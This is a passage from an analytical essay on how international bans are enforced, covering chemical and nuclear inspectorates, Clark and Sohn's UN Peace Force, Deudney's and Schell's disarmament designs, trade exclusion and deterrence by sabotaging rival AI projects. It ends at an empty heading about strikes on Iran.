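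The OPCW's mandate has grown at least once. For years it could say that chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. A separate UN investigation named the culprits in Syria until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 OPCW members voted by 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the organisation assign blame itself. The decision also bound the states that had voted against it, but it covered only chemical weapons and gave the inspectors no means of punishing anybody.

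In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, who was trying to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. American officials accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani believed that Iraqi membership would have weakened the case for war. The United States paid about a fifth of the OPCW's budget, and members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the post. A government that can remove the head of an inspectorate has some influence over what the inspectorate investigates.

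### Why some bans hold

*Global prohibition regimes* (Nadelmann 1990) compares bans on piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals. It argues that such bans arise partly because no state can deal with cross-border crime alone, and partly from moral and emotional motives that have little to do with any state's advantage. It concludes that a ban is hardest to enforce when the activity needs only common materials and no special skill, is easy to hide, is unlikely to be reported, and is in strong demand with no good substitute.

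Home brewing meets all these conditions, while piracy meets few, because its victims complain and stolen ships are hard to hide. The slave trade fell in between, because traders needed ocean-going ships, but buyers wanted the slaves and the victims could not report it. The trade survived the patrols and collapsed when the main buyers' governments closed their ports.

Nuclear weapons require rare materials and great skill, and most governments do not want them. The few governments that seek them want them badly and consider nothing else a substitute. Chemical weapons are much easier to make, but most armies have little use for them. Weak demand has probably done more than inspection to limit violations of the ban on them. Large-scale AI training still requires rare chips, but demand for it is strong and there is no obvious victim to report it.

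Kaufmann and Pape disagree with Nadelmann, who thinks the moral motives persuade people by appealing to a common humanity. They find that British abolitionists cared more about purging their own country of sin and corruption than about foreigners, and succeeded because religious minorities sometimes held the balance of power between the main parties. On this account, Britain kept paying for enforcement because of its domestic politics. A world authority would have no comparable electorate, and its members might lose interest much sooner than Britain did.

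### Comparing the cases

| Body | Force | Targets | Demand for the banned thing | Reliance on one government | Other uses of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave-trade patrols | The navy's own | Traders, later governments | Strong until buyers' governments acted | Almost total | Regime change and then a colony at Lagos |
| US Prohibition agents | Their own, with local police | Individuals | Very strong | Total | Wiretapping law, prisons, drug enforcement |
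| UNSCOM | Borrowed from member states | One defeated state | Strong in Iraq's government | Heavy | American spying and, reportedly, choice of targets |
| IAEA | None | States | Weak in most states, intense in a few | Moderate | None known on a similar scale |
| OPCW | None | States | Weak in most states | Moderate | None known on a similar scale |

A body's access to force explains what kind of misuse was possible better than whether misuse happened. A navy could take Lagos, and armed agents could fill prisons. UNSCOM had no troops, but its information was still valuable enough to steal. The kind of misuse also seems to have depended on whom the body targeted. Prohibition agents had to watch the general population, so they left behind powers over ordinary citizens. Inspectors who deal with governments mostly learn about laboratories and military bases, so misusing that information endangers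 the state that admitted them.

Strong demand for what was banned led to more enforcement but did not make it successful. The Prohibition Bureau's budget and the navy's patrols both expanded for years, while the people they targeted found ways around them. Where demand was weak, as with chemical weapons, member states had little reason to pay for more inspectors.

Reliance on one government divides the five bodies most neatly, since the three that depended mainly on one government are the same three whose means somebody used for other purposes. This is suggestive, but five cases are very few. A feature present in three of the five bodies has a one in ten chance of matching exactly those three by luck. With four such features, the chance that at least one would match is about a third (1 − 0.9⁴), assuming the features are independent.

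The available cases are also skewed, because historians tend to write about enforcers that grew. The US Secret Service, for example, began in 1865 as a squad to catch counterfeiters and took over the full-time protection of presidents after William McKinley's assassination in 1901. In 1908 Congress, worried about a secret police, stopped other departments from borrowing Secret Service agents. The attorney general then hired his own agents, who became the FBI. Hardly anybody writes about the small secretariat in Geneva that oversees trade in endangered species, perhaps because it has simply done its job. There is no full list of single-ban enforcers, so the share that expanded is unknown.

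The atomic and chemical inspectorates probably kept to their narrow mandates largely because they were weak. They have no troops, they need each state's cooperation to enter it, and their members control their funding. Their good behaviour is therefore almost no evidence of how a body with an army would behave. It is slightly better evidence of how a body would handle sensitive information, because their inspectors know the layout of sensitive plants in scores of countries and no one has documented abuses comparable to those reported at UNSCOM. Iran has accused the IAEA of helping its attackers, which the agency denies. But secret misuse is hard to detect, and the public learned about the antennas in Iraq only because officials talked to a newspaper.

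The cases of expansion are also weaker evidence than they look. Britain already had an empire and the strongest navy in the world when it banned the slave trade, and the American government already had police, courts and prisons. Each found new uses for its existing general coercive power through the ban. That is a good reason to worry about having a powerful state enforce a ban, but it does not show that a body created with limited means would make itself powerful, and none of these bodies did.

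## Keeping a central enforcer within its mandate

No ban has ever had a world army to enforce it, but lawyers have designed one in detail. They accepted that an enforcer must be able to overpower a violator, and tried to write rules that would stop it from doing anything else. The fullest design is *World Peace Through World Law* (1958, with new editions in the 1960s), a rewritten UN Charter by Grenville Clark, the leader of the minimalists, and Louis Sohn, a professor of international law at Harvard.

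### Clark and Sohn's plan

Clark and Sohn wanted every country to disarm over ten years, in inspected stages, until a UN Peace Force was the only army left. Their plan combined the most carefully limited army in this literature with one of the widest bans. *New Thinking on an Old Dream* quotes their reason for insisting on complete disarmament. If countries kept even a tenth of the armaments of 1960, they thought, no practicable world police force could deal with every possible aggression or revolt.

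Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, calls the design minimalist because the new body would deal with war rather than all of humanity's problems. It would still have considerable powers. The people of the world would elect the General Assembly, which would pass laws on disarmament and peace. An Executive Council without a veto would replace the Security Council, and world courts would try individuals, including heads of government.

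Clark and Sohn also tried to answer the maximalists' objection that whoever forbids a war must deal with the quarrel behind it. For disputes that the law could not settle, they proposed a board of five mediators and a World Equity Tribunal of 15 members elected for life. The Tribunal's recommendation became binding if four-fifths of the Assembly accepted it, and the UN could then enforce it with sanctions and ultimately with troops. If a dam dried up a neighbour's river, the Tribunal could propose a division of the water and the Assembly could impose it. The same procedure could apply to almost any quarrel that threatened the peace, so the four-fifths requirement would have limited the UN more than its list of powers. Clark and Sohn also made the Charter easier to amend "so that its powers could grow", as Baratta puts it.

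The limits on the army were stricter. According to *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force*, no country's citizens could make up more than 3 per cent of the troops, so at least 34 countries would have had to contribute. The twelve most populous countries, including China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States, could not host any part of the force or supply its top commanders. Sohn later suggested bases in places such as Iceland, Malta and Ceylon, and a command committee of five or seven people from small countries, so that no general could seize power.

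*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* sharply criticizes Sohn for offering no evidence that an army can fight under a committee, or that small countries would have enough experienced officers. Its doubts about soldiers without a country are more worrying. Some planners had suggested the French Foreign Legion as a model, but in 1961 France disbanded paratroop battalions that it thought might mutiny. Mixing nationalities makes it harder for one government to take over the army, but it does not stop the army from acting for itself.

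Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020), in *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*, adapted the plan for a reformed UN. Their standing force would have between 600,000 and 1.2 million volunteers, with a reserve of up to 2.4 million. They estimate that 800,000 troops would cost about $150 billion a year, or $21 per person worldwide, compared with the $234 per person that countries now spend on their armed forces. They would raise the cap on each nationality to 5 per cent but apply it separately to the army, navy, air force and officer corps. No unit of more than 100 people could be made up entirely of one nationality.

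They would divide the world into between 11 and 20 regions, each with 5 to 10 per cent of the troops, weapons stocks and arms factories. A government that seized everything in its region would therefore get at most a tenth of the total. The force could act only on the orders of the Assembly or the Executive Council, except in self-defence. It would normally occupy an illegal plant rather than destroy it, and would return to its bases afterwards.

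The Assembly could exceed the combined ceiling of 3.6 million troops, ignore the nationality caps and buy weapons from outside suppliers if it declared an "extreme emergency". A faction that wanted a larger army would therefore have a strong reason to claim that one existed. The UN's own arms factories would prevent any country from crippling the force by withholding spare parts, but they would also remove one of the few ways countries could restrain it without fighting.

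### Whether to give the force nuclear weapons

Lopez-Claros and colleagues would forbid the force to have any weapons of mass destruction, although they want it to be able to destroy those held by others. Earlier planners were less sure that an international force should go without them. Musto (2020), in *Atoms for Police*, recounts that James Conant privately sketched an international nuclear arsenal in May 1944, more than a year before the first test. Under his plan, an international commission would keep the bombs in Canada, with an air force and 10,000 men to guard them. If any country tried to seize the arsenal, even the United States or Canada, the guards could bomb that country.

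In November 1945 Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, proposed a smaller arrangement. The United States would give 25 atomic bombs to a UN air force with five bases around the world, after which no country would make more. No country could supply more than a fifth of the personnel. A retired general, George Fielding Eliot, objected that this would put everyone's life in the hands of about 5,000 men, and asked who would guard the guardians.

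Conant had raised the same worry with Grenville Clark a few weeks earlier. He wrote that one would want to be sure the force had only enough bombs to destroy a few cities. But such a cap would limit the damage the force could do more than its power to coerce, since a threat to a few cities would be enough to back most demands. Denying the force nuclear weapons removes that danger, but then a country that hid ten bombs might be able to deter the whole world army.

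### Sohn's courts

Sohn described the legal side most fully in an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American journal *Daedalus*. This time he assumed a limited treaty, without a world legislature or a world army. An International Disarmament Organization would carry out inspections, and courts would supervise both the Organization and the states. He started from the principle that no party to the treaty could be allowed to decide the scope of its own obligations.

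The International Court of Justice had 15 judges, only two of them from communist countries, so Sohn doubted that the Soviet Union would trust it. One of his alternatives was eight regional courts, each with three judges from outside the region. Their decisions could be appealed to a court of nine judges, three Western, three communist and three neutral. Neither bloc could win a case there without persuading at least two judges from outside it.

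Inspectors who had used up their yearly quota of visits would need a warrant, which would require reasonable cause to suspect a violation. States, companies and private citizens could sue if inspectors leaked industrial secrets, wrongly classified ordinary goods as war materials or singled out one country for stricter treatment. They could also seek an injunction before the inspectors acted. Most safeguards in this literature only restrain an enforcer, but this one would also let a state ask the court to order an inspection if the Organization had ignored some country for too long.

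Sohn's rules for amendments address Herbert Briggs's worry about a body that defines its own authority. The Organization could propose technical changes, for example when someone invented a new weapon. The court would decide whether the change fitted the treaty's basic aims and division of powers, and two-thirds of an assembly, including most of the principal powers, would have to approve it. Larger changes would need ratification by nearly all the principal powers. If the assembly rejected a change that inspectors needed, the court could release states from obligations that nobody could check any longer, whereas most drafters would give the enforcers more power.

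Sohn acknowledged that his penalties might be useless against a superpower, though he thought they would be enough against most countries. They would rise slowly, from prosecutions of individuals in their own country's courts to trade embargoes and frozen assets. The last remedy was to cancel the treaty, or threaten to, so that the violator faced a new arms race and the blame for it. The other states would first have to prove their case in court, though they could start rearming in an emergency. Cancellation is a reasonable penalty if a violation gives a country an advantage that others can match, but it doesn't help if one violation is enough for catastrophe.

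### Four kinds of limit

Clark and Sohn mainly restricted what their army could have, and Sohn's essay mainly restricted what inspectors could do. Drafters can also limit what a body may learn or pass on, and how long its powers last. No single kind of limit blocks all five ways powers can spread: reuse of the means of enforcement, powers inferred by courts, extension of the ban to nearby conduct, involvement in disputes, and capture.

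| What the limit restricts | Examples | Works best against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the body may do | Listed powers, warrants, courts | Extension of the ban; involvement in disputes | Inferred powers; capture of the courts |
| What it has | Caps on troops, no nuclear weapons, specialised equipment | Reuse of means; the harm a captor could do | Inferred powers; extension of the ban |
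| What it may learn or pass on | Confidentiality rules, destruction of data | Reuse of information; capture by a government that wants secrets | Misuse of troops; involvement in disputes |
| How long its powers last | Sunset clauses, yearly budgets | Inferred powers; gradual extension of the ban | A sudden seizure of power; capture by a large contributor |

Limits on an enforcer's capabilities are the most reliable of these because they work even if nobody obeys the charter. Inspectors equipped only with radiation detectors cannot occupy a parliament, even if their director orders it or a judge allows it. These limits also weaken enforcement the most, since an enforcer without bombers cannot bomb a violator either.

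Limits on information impose a comparatively small burden and would have helped in Iraq, where American officials used what inspectors had learned. An inspectorate could report only whether a site had passed, and destroy its recordings after a month. But some violations, such as small thefts of uranium, show up only in several years of records. Sohn's confidentiality rule had an exception for disclosures that the treaty's purposes required, and a determined government could interpret that exception very broadly. Experts on loan from a member state would also still remember what they had learned after the recordings were destroyed.

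A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless members renew it. It could greatly limit the powers that courts infer. In the earlier example, an authority that gained unintended powers more easily than it lost them ended up holding a given one 80 per cent of the time. If such powers also lapsed every ten years unless members renewed them, and the chance of renewal was one in two, the figure would fall to about 22 per cent. Putting an end date on the ban itself would be riskier, because a country could prepare for that date. Drafters could make the ban permanent and let only the added powers expire.

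Yearly budgets work similarly, as the IAEA's unpaid bills show, but they give the most influence to whoever pays the most. The 2020 plan has the Assembly approve the army's budget, but an army with its own bases, weapons stocks and factories might be able to ignore, for some time, a vote to stop its pay.

### When the suspect sits on the council

These limits are hardest to reconcile with enforcement when the suspected violator helps run the enforcer. Suppose a great power belongs to an authority that enforces a ban on nuclear weapons. Its citizens make up 5 per cent of the authority's troops. It has one of the 15 seats on the governing council, and four other members depend on it for trade or protection. Inspectors find signs of a secret enrichment plant on the great power's territory.

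If the charter gives the great power a veto, nothing happens. If military action needs a two-thirds majority, or ten of the fifteen votes, the great power and its four friends vote against, so all ten other members must agree. Suppose each of the ten has a 90 per cent chance of voting for action if the country is guilty, and a 40 per cent chance if it is innocent but the evidence is misleading. If they decide independently, different rules would give the following results.

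| Voting rule | Votes needed | Chance of action if guilty | Chance of action if innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds, everyone votes | 10 of the 10 others | 35% | 0.01% |
| Two-thirds, suspect excluded | 10 of the 10 others | 35% | 0.01% |
| Simple majority, everyone votes | 8 of the 10 others | 93% | 1.2% |
| Two-thirds, suspect and its friends excluded | 7 of the 10 others | 99% | 5.5% |
| Two-thirds, suspect has no friends | 10 of the 14 others | 99% | 1.8% |

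The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. A rule strict enough to make a wrongful attack on the great power almost impossible also lets that power get away with about two in three real violations. Under the same rule, an innocent country without allies would be about 170 times as likely to be attacked as an innocent great power.

A common reply is that the accused should not vote. In this example, excluding it changes nothing, because two-thirds of 14, rounded up, is still ten votes. Excluding its allies too makes a large difference, but somebody would have to decide who counts as an ally. A coalition that controlled that decision could accuse its opponents one by one and remove them from the council.

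Drafters can also let a measure go ahead unless the council votes to stop it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections. A charter could impose trade sanctions on any country that kept inspectors out for 30 days, unless the council voted to lift them. A great power would then need ten votes to escape a penalty, where before it needed only six to block one. This works best when the trigger is a fact that everyone can see, such as a locked gate. It is less useful when the evidence is a few unusual particles in a soil sample, because somebody has to interpret them and could be bribed or threatened. It also suits sanctions better than military force, because few governments would agree to an automatic war.

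Lopez-Claros and colleagues, following Clark and Sohn, include a partial trigger. Under the present Charter, the Security Council "may" use force if other measures are inadequate. In their version, the Assembly or the Executive Council "shall direct" the Peace Force to act. But members would still have to find that the other measures were inadequate, and a reluctant member could vote against that finding.

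The remaining reply is to separate the people who establish the facts from the people who use force. *A Suggested Charter of the United Nations for the Future* (1990) would create an Inspection Corps distinct from its Peace Force, so a general who wanted an excuse for an attack would need it from inspectors he did not command. The Corps could not employ citizens of the two most privileged members of the Security Council, and no other country could supply more than 5 per cent of its staff.

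Independent fact-finding also makes the voting rules work better. The chances in the table assume that the ten members judge separately. If they all relied on the same misleading satellite photographs, they would tend to make the same mistake. In the extreme case, they would all vote together and attack an innocent country 40 per cent of the time under any of these rules. Two inspectorates with separate sources would help more than requiring a larger majority, but they would take longer, which could give a country racing to build a bomb more time.

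Even if the voting worked perfectly, the enforcers would still have to win. The 2020 plan would have each country lend the UN a tenth of its troops during disarmament. A great power with a tenth of the world's soldiers would keep 9 per cent of the world total, and all the other countries' contributions would also come to 9 per cent (a tenth of the remaining 90). Any country with a larger army would outnumber the troops available to stop it, unless others sent more. In the same issue of Daedalus, Thomas Schelling doubted that an international authority would have the resolve to make a terrible collective decision over a small or gradual violation.

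Clark and Sohn avoided the problem of superior national armies by proposing to disarm every country, which an authority limited to one prohibition could not do. If its army were small enough and its council cautious enough to keep it within its mandate, such an authority could probably enforce its ban against most countries but not against the few most powerful ones.

### A federation that members can leave

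James Yunker, an American economist, goes further than Clark and Sohn in protecting members and accepts weaker enforcement in return. In *New Thinking on an Old Dream* he proposes a Federal Union of Democratic Nations with an elected legislature, taxes, courts and a nuclear-armed force about the size of the French or British one. Members would have the right to leave at any time, and they could keep any armed forces they wanted, including nuclear weapons, so that they would also have the means to leave.

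Under Yunker's proposal, every law would need a majority, perhaps 60 per cent, on two separate counts. One would weight each representative's vote by their district's population and the other by the revenue the district provided. Under a 60 per cent rule, districts that paid just over 40 per cent of the revenue could block any law, however few people lived there. Yunker wanted to rule out global tyranny, and his main example is a poor majority that taxes the rich countries heavily and uses the army to stop them from leaving. He thinks people overestimate the risk of tyranny because they wrongly assume a world government would have to be all-powerful.

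Yunker's safeguards are probably the strongest in this literature against all five ways that powers can spread, because a member that disliked any new power could leave with its army intact. But they also leave out most of what a ban requires. The Union could not forbid its members to have nuclear weapons, since its constitution would guarantee their right to them. If it banned dangerous AI training and inspectors found an illegal data centre, the owner's government could leave the Union immediately and keep the data centre running. Yunker accepts that the limits would make the Union less effective in the short run, and treats general disarmament as a goal for many decades later.

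The Union would still have some influence, because a government might give up a forbidden project to keep the benefits of membership. Yunker expects those benefits to attract members as the European Union's market did. But Britain, which he cites as a country drawn in by that market, voted to leave in 2016, the year after his essay appeared. If a government expected an illegal project to bring it wealth or military dominance, losing its membership would matter little by comparison. Yunker's Union could therefore do little about a powerful member that changed its mind, though it could enforce a ban that its members already had good reasons to keep.

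## Enforcement without a central force

Yunker's Union would let its members keep their armies, so it could enforce very little against the strongest of them. Other writers accept that states will keep most of the world's force and argue that states could enforce a narrow ban themselves. They could bind one another by law and inspection, threaten to rearm if anyone cheats, shut violators out of trade, or sabotage forbidden projects.

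### Deudney's order without a ruler

Debates about world order usually contrast anarchy, in which nobody stands above states, with hierarchy, in which somebody rules them. Daniel Deudney proposes a third arrangement, "negarchy", in which members restrain one another through law, divided powers and mutual inspection, and nobody is in command. His model is the early American union, in which the states kept their own militias and the central government had few troops. That union ended in a civil war over whether members could leave, so the example is only partly reassuring.

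Governments keep large armies, secret services and leaders who can act alone mainly because they have foreign enemies. Deudney points out that a world body would have none. As Craig explains, Deudney infers that its founders could leave out the whole apparatus of external security and so deprive the body of the means to oppress anyone. If Deudney is right, the body would have no general coercive power at all, which is a stronger limit than a narrow mandate.

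*Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* describes a later version of the design. Earlier thinkers planned a world state and then looked for checks strong enough to control it, but according to the paper they never found any. Its proposal is to start with arms control and deepen it step by step until states have formed a nuclear union, from which members could withdraw. Nobody, including the union itself, could possess ready-to-use nuclear weapons, and the union's organs would ideally have almost no capacity for violence.

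Members would amend their constitutions in parallel so that no leader could decide alone to use nuclear weapons. Courts open to everyone could try officials who broke the rules, and heads of state would lose part of their immunity. Deudney wants this to work "without building and empowering a general enforcer of restraint".

Much of the design concerns weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. The world's supply would roughly fill a school basketball gymnasium, and it gives off radiation that instruments can detect. States would list what they had, stop making plutonium and enrich less uranium. They would dismantle their weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them at isolated, heavily fortified sites with air and missile defences. The sites would be alike in every country, and members would monitor one another's. The purpose is to lengthen the time between deciding to use nuclear weapons and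 being able to use them.

Deudney would also open weapons laboratories to foreign scientists, an idea the physicist Niels Bohr proposed in 1950. To keep later generations from forgetting the danger, Deudney suggests that members might occasionally explode a bomb together in a remote place, with the officials responsible for nuclear weapons sitting as close as safety allowed.

### Craig's reply

Craig doubts that such an order could remain without a ruler. Bombs are small and easy to hide, and one in the hands of a rogue state would be a mortal threat to a disarmed world. He asks how a body charged with preventing this could avoid acquiring substantial state powers. It would need the power to search anywhere and to compel any government that refused.

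In 2012 Deudney and John Ikenberry called for the United States to use its power to spread liberal institutions. Craig's other objection is that only the United States could lead such a project, and that Russia and China would refuse to join for the same reasons Stalin did in 1946. The union would then face nuclear-armed outsiders, so it would need a foreign policy, an arsenal and somebody in command of it, which Deudney's design was supposed to make unnecessary. If the United States instead sought enough nuclear superiority to force Russia and China to give in, and succeeded, the result would be an American world state.

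This is a serious problem for the claim that a world body has no outside enemies, which is true only if every powerful state joins and stays. Deudney's right of withdrawal makes the problem worse, since any member that left could become an outside enemy within a year.

The charge of American rule fits the 2012 programme better than the later design, which gives no state a leading role. Deudney now suggests that the countries that have already renounced nuclear weapons could begin on their own, with shared education and ceremonies, and press the others to follow. Craig also asks whether the United States would disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the controlling body. It surely would not, but this matters less if there is not much of a central body to dominate and each side watches the other's sites.

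Craig's remedy, a world state with a monopoly of major weapons, has a similar problem at the start. He accepts that it could come only through compromise among the great powers, and governments willing to accept a ruler might well accept something weaker. Craig would answer that nothing weaker could guarantee that everyone had disarmed, but a world state could not guarantee it either, because its inspectors could miss a hidden bomb. Its only advantage would be in responding to one, because it would still have bombs of its own, while Deudney's union would have to rely on its members' ability to rebuild theirs. Deudney's courts would also depend on the members, since only a country's own police could arrest its leader without a war.

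Craig therefore shows that a partial union would need an army and a commander. His argument extends to a complete union only if the threat to rearm is a poor substitute for a central arsenal.

### Deterrence without weapons

The American journalist Jonathan Schell based a plan on that threat in *The Abolition* (1984). Nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, so any state that gave them up could build them again. Schell argued that this ability could deter cheating by itself, because a government that secretly built a bomb would gain little if its rivals could soon do the same. According to a reader's letter in The New York Review of Books that year, Schell hoped countries could be ready to rearm in about a month.

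According to *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, a hostile account in The New Republic, Schell would begin with a freeze, continue with a treaty of abolition and then allow defences against nuclear attack. Defences would make a cheat's first few bombs less useful and give victims more time to rearm. But a cheat that had defences could also shelter from the response, as the arms-control specialist Christopher Ford points out in *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* (2010).

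Ford traces the idea back to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's plan to spread atomic plants across several countries. He distinguishes the ability to rearm that any country with a nuclear industry has as a by-product, regardless of any treaty, from a deliberate programme that a country could maintain, with staff, factories and plans for rebuilding an arsenal.

How well the threat works depends on timing. Suppose a cheat needs *B* days to build its first bomb, its rivals need *R* days to build theirs, and they notice the cheating after *d* days and start building at once. They have *B* − *d* days to stop the cheat by other means. If they fail, it will be the only nuclear power for *d* + *R* − *B* days. The figures below are invented.

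| Cheat's building time (days) | Rivals' building time (days) | Days until rivals notice | Days left to stop the first bomb | Days as the only nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 365 | 365 | 20 | 345 | 20 |
| 365 | 365 | 200 | 165 | 200 |
| 30 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

If a cheating state and its rivals build nuclear weapons equally fast, the cheat's monopoly lasts exactly as long as the rivals took to notice, whether rearming takes a month or a year. But slower rearmament for everyone gives the rivals much longer to bomb or blockade the cheat before it has a weapon. This favours Deudney's long delay over Schell's delay of a month, and it makes good inspection more important than rapid weapons production.

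The British scientist Solly Zuckerman, a former government adviser, replied in The New York Review of Books that a country which had got rid of all its weapons could not possibly rearm in about a month. He also thought the question hardly mattered, because the nuclear powers would never dismantle their arsenals. Ford's account of American experience gives some support to Zuckerman's doubt about speed. After the United States stopped making plutonium cores and an unusual material for its W-76 warhead, it struggled to relearn how to make them. A programme to rebuild weapons that nobody expects to need would lose funding and talented staff year after year. Ford thinks dictatorships could probably sustain such a programme more easily than democracies.

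Thomas Schelling had the opposite worry, that countries could rearm quickly. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) he imagines the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen other countries with "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of one another's nuclear facilities to attack. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer compartment of his refrigerator, and he thinks any responsible government would make sure it had some available in a crisis and would have to assume that others had done the same. He writes that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", and whoever finished a bomb first could bomb its rivals' factories or demand their surrender.

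Schelling's best evidence is the Second World War. In 1939 nobody had nuclear weapons, but by 1945 the United States had invented, built and used them. A government that was losing a major war would have every reason to build them again, whatever it had signed. He prefers much smaller arsenals to none. He does mention one possible solution, in which rivals in a crisis agree to build small arsenals together, supervised by the inspectors who had been checking that they had none.

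Slow rearmament in one country and fast rearmament in another would be worse than what either Zuckerman or Schelling feared, though the two seem to contradict each other. In the last row of the table, a well-prepared cheat faces rivals who have let their programmes decay, and its monopoly lasts 50 days instead of 20. Deudney's identical sites would reduce such differences, and the fortifications would make a surprise attack on them less tempting, but neither would help against plutonium in a freezer. Ford adds that once one country began to rebuild, many others might follow, including some that had never had the bomb.

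Alex Bollfrass, in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (2009), answers that Schelling overrates what a country could achieve with a handful of weapons. That is plausible when the victims are large and have strong conventional forces. By 2010 Schell himself relied on those forces, writing in The Nation's *Reaching Zero* that elaborate plans for rearmament were unnecessary because the threatened countries' conventional forces "would surely suffice" against a cheat. But in *The Power of Abolition*, a comment on another abolition proposal, he conceded that if Russia were the violator, other countries could stop it only by returning to nuclear arms.

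If a great power breaks the ban, then, the penalty is that the ban ends. Roy McFarlane, reviewing Schell's *The Abolition* (1984) for a Canadian peace newspaper, complained that Schell's plan continued the policy of deterrence, and he was right. Deterrence may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, because states have already lived with one another's arsenals for decades. It suits AI much less well, because if the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, a second country that builds one in response adds to the danger.

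### Shutting violators out

Retaliation in kind is a poor way to enforce many rules. If a country lets poachers kill its rhinoceroses, its neighbours gain nothing by killing their own. *Outcasting*, by the Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro (2011), describes an alternative that many treaties already use. Members deny a violator some of the benefits of cooperation, without needing to threaten violence. The treaty body usually cannot punish anyone itself and relies on its members to exclude the violator.

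Hathaway and Shapiro argue that a legal system needs some way of making people comply, but doesn't need its own police. They are answering the old complaint that international law is not really law because no police force enforces it. They point out that medieval Iceland had law but left its enforcement to private individuals, who could shun or expel an outlaw. The medieval Church enforced its law by excommunication.

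The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is their most developed example. Members may trade certain controlled substances only with other members, which gives outsiders a reason to join and members something to lose. If a member breaks its limits, the treaty organisation can suspend its trading rights, and all other members must then stop trading those substances with it. The penalty does not have to be proportionate to the harm. The drafters created a private benefit, access to a market, to protect a public one, the ozone layer.

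Some treaties affect even countries that have not signed them. Members of the convention on endangered species may not accept a listed plant or animal without the right papers, even from a non-member. Customs officers can apply this rule without a court because the standard is clear and the penalty is simply to refuse the shipment. Most other treaties that call on countries unharmed by a violation to help punish it require a ruling first, since members who punished one another on suspicion alone could soon destroy the cooperation they were trying to protect.

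A ban on AI training could use both methods. The coalition in Scher and colleagues' draft would refuse by default to sell AI chips to outsiders. This sanction would be more powerful than most, because a violator would lose the main ingredient for AI training as well as some trade. A ban on nuclear weapons could similarly withhold reactor fuel.

Exclusion works only on a country that has something to lose. Hathaway and Shapiro's example is Burma under military rule, which was already so isolated in 2011 that other countries had few benefits left to withdraw. Exclusion also harms the countries that impose it. In a dispute over internet gambling, the World Trade Organization allowed Antigua up to $21 million a year in retaliation against the United States. Antigua, which relied on the United States for 58 per cent of its imports and for regional security, had not retaliated when Hathaway and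 Shapiro wrote.

Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting "favors the powerful over the weak". In *Gary Bass Responds to Hathaway and Shapiro on Outcasting* (2011), the political scientist Gary Bass noted that China was deeply involved in world trade but too powerful for others to exclude easily, and that it had long supported Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe. In *Hathaway and Shapiro Respond* (2011), they agreed that no country could cut itself off from China without serious harm, and that China had often undermined other countries' sanctions by trading with the targeted governments.

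A single country that refuses to join sanctions can weaken them substantially. Suppose a violator earns 100 units a year from trade, 30 of them from such a country. Sanctions can then cost it at most 70 units a year. If the outside country also buys half of what the others stop buying, the loss falls to 35. A government with enough to gain from its forbidden project might readily accept that.

Hathaway and Shapiro think the most significant limit of outcasting is that it is nonviolent. Members can stop buying from or selling to a violator without its cooperation. But if a port authority forbids an unsafe tanker to sail and the crew leaves anyway, somebody has to stop the ship. Withholding chips is mostly a matter of refusing to trade, with national police to deal with smugglers. But once a country has enough chips, other countries cannot switch them off by refusing to trade. Outcasting is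 therefore a good way to make a project slow and expensive, and to persuade governments with modest ambitions that it isn't worthwhile, but it is much less effective against a state that is already close to success.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang rely on more forceful methods. They expect that if a rival tried to build an AI able to dominate everyone else, any great power would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The threatened power might use spies to quietly corrupt a training run or hackers to damage a data centre's power supply or cooling, and if these failed it might attack with missiles. Because each government knows this, none has much to gain from racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,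 or MAIM, and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, but the two work differently. Nuclear retaliation can deter even if it comes late, because the attacker will still suffer, while sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes. A nuclear standoff is also more stable when both sides protect their weapons, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires every project to stay vulnerable. If a country moves its chips into a mountain, even just to protect them from thieves, it weakens the deterrent and gives its rivals a reason to attack before the move is complete.

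The saboteur also needs to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that governments watching chips and data centres could miss an advance in algorithms. They might attack too late, or attack a project that did not pose the threat they feared. Some needless attacks are unavoidable if the stakes are high enough. If a government strikes as soon as it sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival is about to succeed, and its estimates are accurate, four out of five of its attacks will be needless.

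Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that leading AI projects are hard to conceal from a determined intelligence service and that threats can deter even if the line that triggers them isn't perfectly precise. Both points are reasonable while training takes thousands of staff and buildings that use as much power as a city. They become weaker as algorithms improve and smaller sites become sufficient, a trend that also weakens a treaty based on counting chips.

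MAIM also differs from the other arrangements because governments do not have to agree on what it prohibits. Each decides for itself which foreign projects are intolerable. A government that wanted to cripple a competitor's industry could describe an ordinary data centre as a threat, with no inspectors to contradict it. Scher and colleagues' draft would let members attack illegal projects but require them to justify themselves, partly in an attempt to regulate this kind of sabotage.

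### The strikes on Iran

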